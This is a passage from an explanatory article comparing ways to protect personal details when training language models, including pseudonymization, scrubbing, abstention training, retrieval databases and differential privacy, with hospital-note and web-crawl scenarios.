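|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Luleh Adefagam | 7:66 PM | 1.33% | 0 |
| Faker | Brittney Reeves | 08:18:09 | 2.99% | 1,877 |
| Hybrid | Avurem Karecupu | 04:04:48 | 4.32% | 1,845 |

The fourth column measures leakage from a small Llama model trained on each kind of fake. For each of 301 training records with a name blanked out, the attacker ranked 50 candidate names by how well they fitted. The study concludes that realistic fakes make a model leak more, but the evidence is weak because the percentages correspond to 4, 9 and 13 correct guesses, and random guessing would get about 6. The hybrid leaked the most even though its fake names were pseudo-words, so realistic names can't explain the difference.

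The stronger argument for pseudo-words is that they rarely match a real person's name. The study's filter compares fakes only with the training data, so it would miss a real Brittney Reeves who doesn't appear there. A real Luleh Adefagam is much less likely, although random syllables will occasionally form someone's name.

The same method would also make fake details harder to believe. It might turn Tennick's birth date into "72 Dolup 5306", which is clearly not a date. If the software missed her name, the model would learn nonsense about her instead of a plausible but false birth date.

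However, a model trained on pseudo-words may write them in its own output. The study also measured how well a Gemma model predicted new text after training on pseudo-words or on masked text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, its perplexity (lower is better) on words other than personal details was 7% lower with pseudo-words and 29% higher with masks. When the personal details were included, it was 120% higher with pseudo-words and 62% higher with masks, presumably because the pseudo-word model had learned to predict invented names where real ones appeared. The comparison isn't entirely fair to masking, because the pseudo-word model had an extra training objective and more accurate labels for the personal details.

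Leaving the pseudo-words or placeholders such as [DATE] out of the loss should make the model less likely to write them. This would take little extra work because the replacement software already locates them. None of these studies tested both together, replacing personal details and leaving the replacements out of the loss.

### Marking the altered text

Slocum and colleagues found that a notice saying a document contains false statements does little to stop a model from learning the plausible ones. Telling the model to pretend that the false content was true did stop the model from learning it, but only when the training text was in the form of a chat, and most pretraining text isn't.

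Marking individual words as unreliable may work better. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model in training learns to predict each word and then uses that word to predict what comes next. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training text with plausible but wrong ones and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Leaving the wrong words out of the loss repaired none of the damage. Adding a signal to the input that marked each wrong word as unreliable repaired about 40%.

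These results are about general text prediction, not false statements about people. Fake names should also do less damage of this kind than random wrong words. Yuan and colleagues found that, as context, plausible replacements did more harm than random ones only when they didn't fit the text that followed, and a biography usually makes as much sense with "Greta Hollin" as with "Orla Tennick". A fake birth date fits less well if the text later gives the person's age.

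A model also shouldn't learn to write the marker. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two large models trained on text containing a special marker. The model whose loss excluded the marker behaved much more safely after fine-tuning on risky advice. The study doesn't explain why, and it didn't involve personal details.

Developers could also label whole documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text, which helps a model distinguish a joke about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, from a biography of him. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. A developer could label pseudonymized documents in the same way, hoping that the model would keep their contents separate from what it tells users.

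However, labels may make it harder for a model to tell what kind of text it is dealing with when a prompt is as short as "Who is Orla Tennick?" *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial text, found that models trained with labels were worse at this than models trained without them when prompts were short, but about as good when prompts were longer.

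### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Abstention training addresses invention most directly, because it changes what a model does when it lacks a fact. The developer should pair "I don't know" with questions the model can't answer, as Kang and colleagues did. The developer can identify these by asking the pretrained model each question several times. The training set should also include questions the model can answer, so that it doesn't learn to abstain on everything.

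Applying this to private people would require a developer to collect thousands of their names to write the questions. Invented names avoid this problem. The correct answer to "When was Greta Hollin born?" is "I don't know", and if a real person has that name, the training does little harm because the model learns no false fact about her. Realistic names are better than pseudo-words, since a model trained only on questions about names like Luleh Adefagam might learn to abstain only when a name looks strange.

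The main danger is that the model will stop answering questions about public figures. Strengthening abstention in Nguyen and colleagues' models also made them decline more questions they should have answered. The risk is probably greatest for minor public figures. A model that has seen a local mayor's name in a few dozen articles may treat the mayor as a private person. A developer should test the model on minor public figures as well as on private people. None of the studies described here trained a model to abstain about private people and then ran both tests.

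### Looking facts up

A model that looks facts up has less need to memorize or guess them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built this into pretraining:

1. A language model goes through the training text and extracts facts, such as Napoleon's birth date, into a database.
2. It inserts a database request into the text before each fact.
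3. During training, the facts stay in the text but are left out of the loss, so the model learns to make the request instead of memorizing the answer.
4. When the finished model writes a request, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the answer.

The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the database of 54.6 million facts. The database raised a 382-million-parameter model's accuracy score on biographies from 14.0 to 31.9 out of 100, close to the 34.0 of a model about 18 times larger. The model didn't improve by writing less, since its biographies contained about as many claims as they did without the database. About two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported.

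The developer can correct a fact in the database, or delete Tennick's entries if she asks, and the change takes effect without retraining the model. The database still contains other people's personal details, so the developer has to control who can query it.

The program can also return details about the wrong person, because it accepts any entry that is similar enough to the request. After the deletion, a request about Orla Tennick might return the birth date of an Arlo Tennick. The researchers don't report how often this happens. Searching the open web can also bring up the wrong person, and a system can misread the pages it finds, as the AI Overview about James Keene seems to show. Zhao and colleagues found that small models given whole Wikipedia articles could be distracted by irrelevant information.

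### How the five methods compare

In the last column, "measured" means an experiment tested the effect, "inferred" means the effect follows from theory or related experiments, and "unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Method | Protection against memorization | Loss of usefulness | Expected effect on fabrication | Evidence for that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Complete for a person if no copy remains, but can expose other people's details | Everything else in the deleted text | The model may still guess about the person | Inferred |
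| Scrubbing | Strong for details the software finds | Moderate, and severe for factual recall if it removes all names | Less guessing, but the model may write placeholders | Measured with search results, unknown without them |
| Name replacement | Hides the name, but other details may identify the person | Small for most language tasks, larger for facts about well-known people | False statements about real people who share a fake name | Measured for extreme collisions, unknown for people with other names |
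| Detail replacement | Strong for the details it changes | Small for language, severe for facts about the people affected | False statements about the named person | Measured for facts repeated many times, unknown for a few mentions |
| Differential privacy | Proven for details in one or very few protected units | Often large | Guesses where the model failed to learn a fact | Measured for whole articles, unknown for questions about private people |

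Replacing personal details with fake ones while keeping real names is the method most clearly worth avoiding, because it trains the model on false statements about identifiable people. Scrubbing protects the same details without doing this.

### Hospital notes for fine-tuning

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a model to summarize its notes, and Tennick is a patient. The hospital knows its patients' names, so it can search the notes for them instead of relying only on a general detector. The model doesn't need to store facts about any patient, because its input can include the relevant notes whenever a doctor uses it.

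The best choice here is probably to replace names with pseudo-words, shift each patient's dates by a fixed amount, and leave both out of the loss. Replacing the name breaks the link between Tennick and her diagnosis, which would remain if her real name were only left out of the loss. Leaving the fakes out of the loss makes the model less likely to write one patient's fake name into another patient's summary. If the hospital also wants to share the notes with researchers, realistic fake names are better at hiding any real ones the software missed.

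Boutet and colleagues left out every word that occurs in only one patient's records. This protects patients further but could make the model worse at rare conditions, because the omitted words may include the names of unusual diseases and drugs. These words made up 60% of the distinct words in the notes but less than 3% of the text. They found no loss of accuracy at identifying smokers or conditions related to obesity, but those are common.

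How a developer leaves words out also matters. When Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, they replaced identifying words with blank padding, so the model couldn't read those words either. It predicted text less well than the fill-in-the-blank models, which they attribute to the missing context.

Differential privacy is harder to recommend for a small hospital. In Boutet and colleagues' test, a model trained with it revealed only about 2% of the identifying words, but its accuracy at filling in words fell to about 50%. *TRAP* (2026) also reports that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning on student essays and clinical cases. The loss was much smaller in Szep and colleagues' test on 26,306 discharge summaries. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, as may Boutet and colleagues' use of batches of only eight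 examples, since private training works best with large batches.

*TRAP* describes an alternative that doesn't require finding the personal details. The method trains a reference model on the other half of the records and penalizes the main model whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. The reference model wasn't trained on Tennick's record, so the penalty discourages memorizing her birth date but not learning common medical phrases. The method reduced memorization to near the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, but it has no formal guarantee.

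None of these methods removes what the model learned before the hospital fine-tuned it. Boutet and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can still reveal personal details from its pretraining data, and that the pretraining and fine-tuning data may interact to cause hallucinations. Either self-distillation or adding known facts at the end of fine-tuning may help preserve what the model already knew.

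### A web crawl for pretraining

A developer pretraining a model on trillions of words from the web has no list of the people they mention. Replacing every name would do great damage, as Cohen and colleagues' experiment with placeholders showed, because users expect the model to know facts such as who the president of France is. VaultGemma's large loss of factual knowledge is a similar argument against applying differential privacy to all of pretraining.

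The developer could start by deleting duplicates and pages that consist mainly of personal records, such as people-search listings, and by replacing email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers with placeholders. These steps remove details that a general model rarely needs, without adding false ones.

News stories and biographies are harder because they mix public and private people. One could count how many independent websites mention each name and leave the personal details of rarely mentioned people out of the loss. The model would then learn a president's birth date from the web but not Tennick's. Common names would cause mistakes, because a private James Smith would look famous when thousands of people share his name. But any private details left in by mistake would still be true, whereas pseudonymization that misses a real name can leave it beside false details.

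These steps would leave the model with less information about private people, so the developer would also have to discourage guessing. Abstention training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for Tennick's birthday, and web search could supply facts about people who do have a public role. For a private person, the model should answer only if it finds a page that clearly refers to that person.
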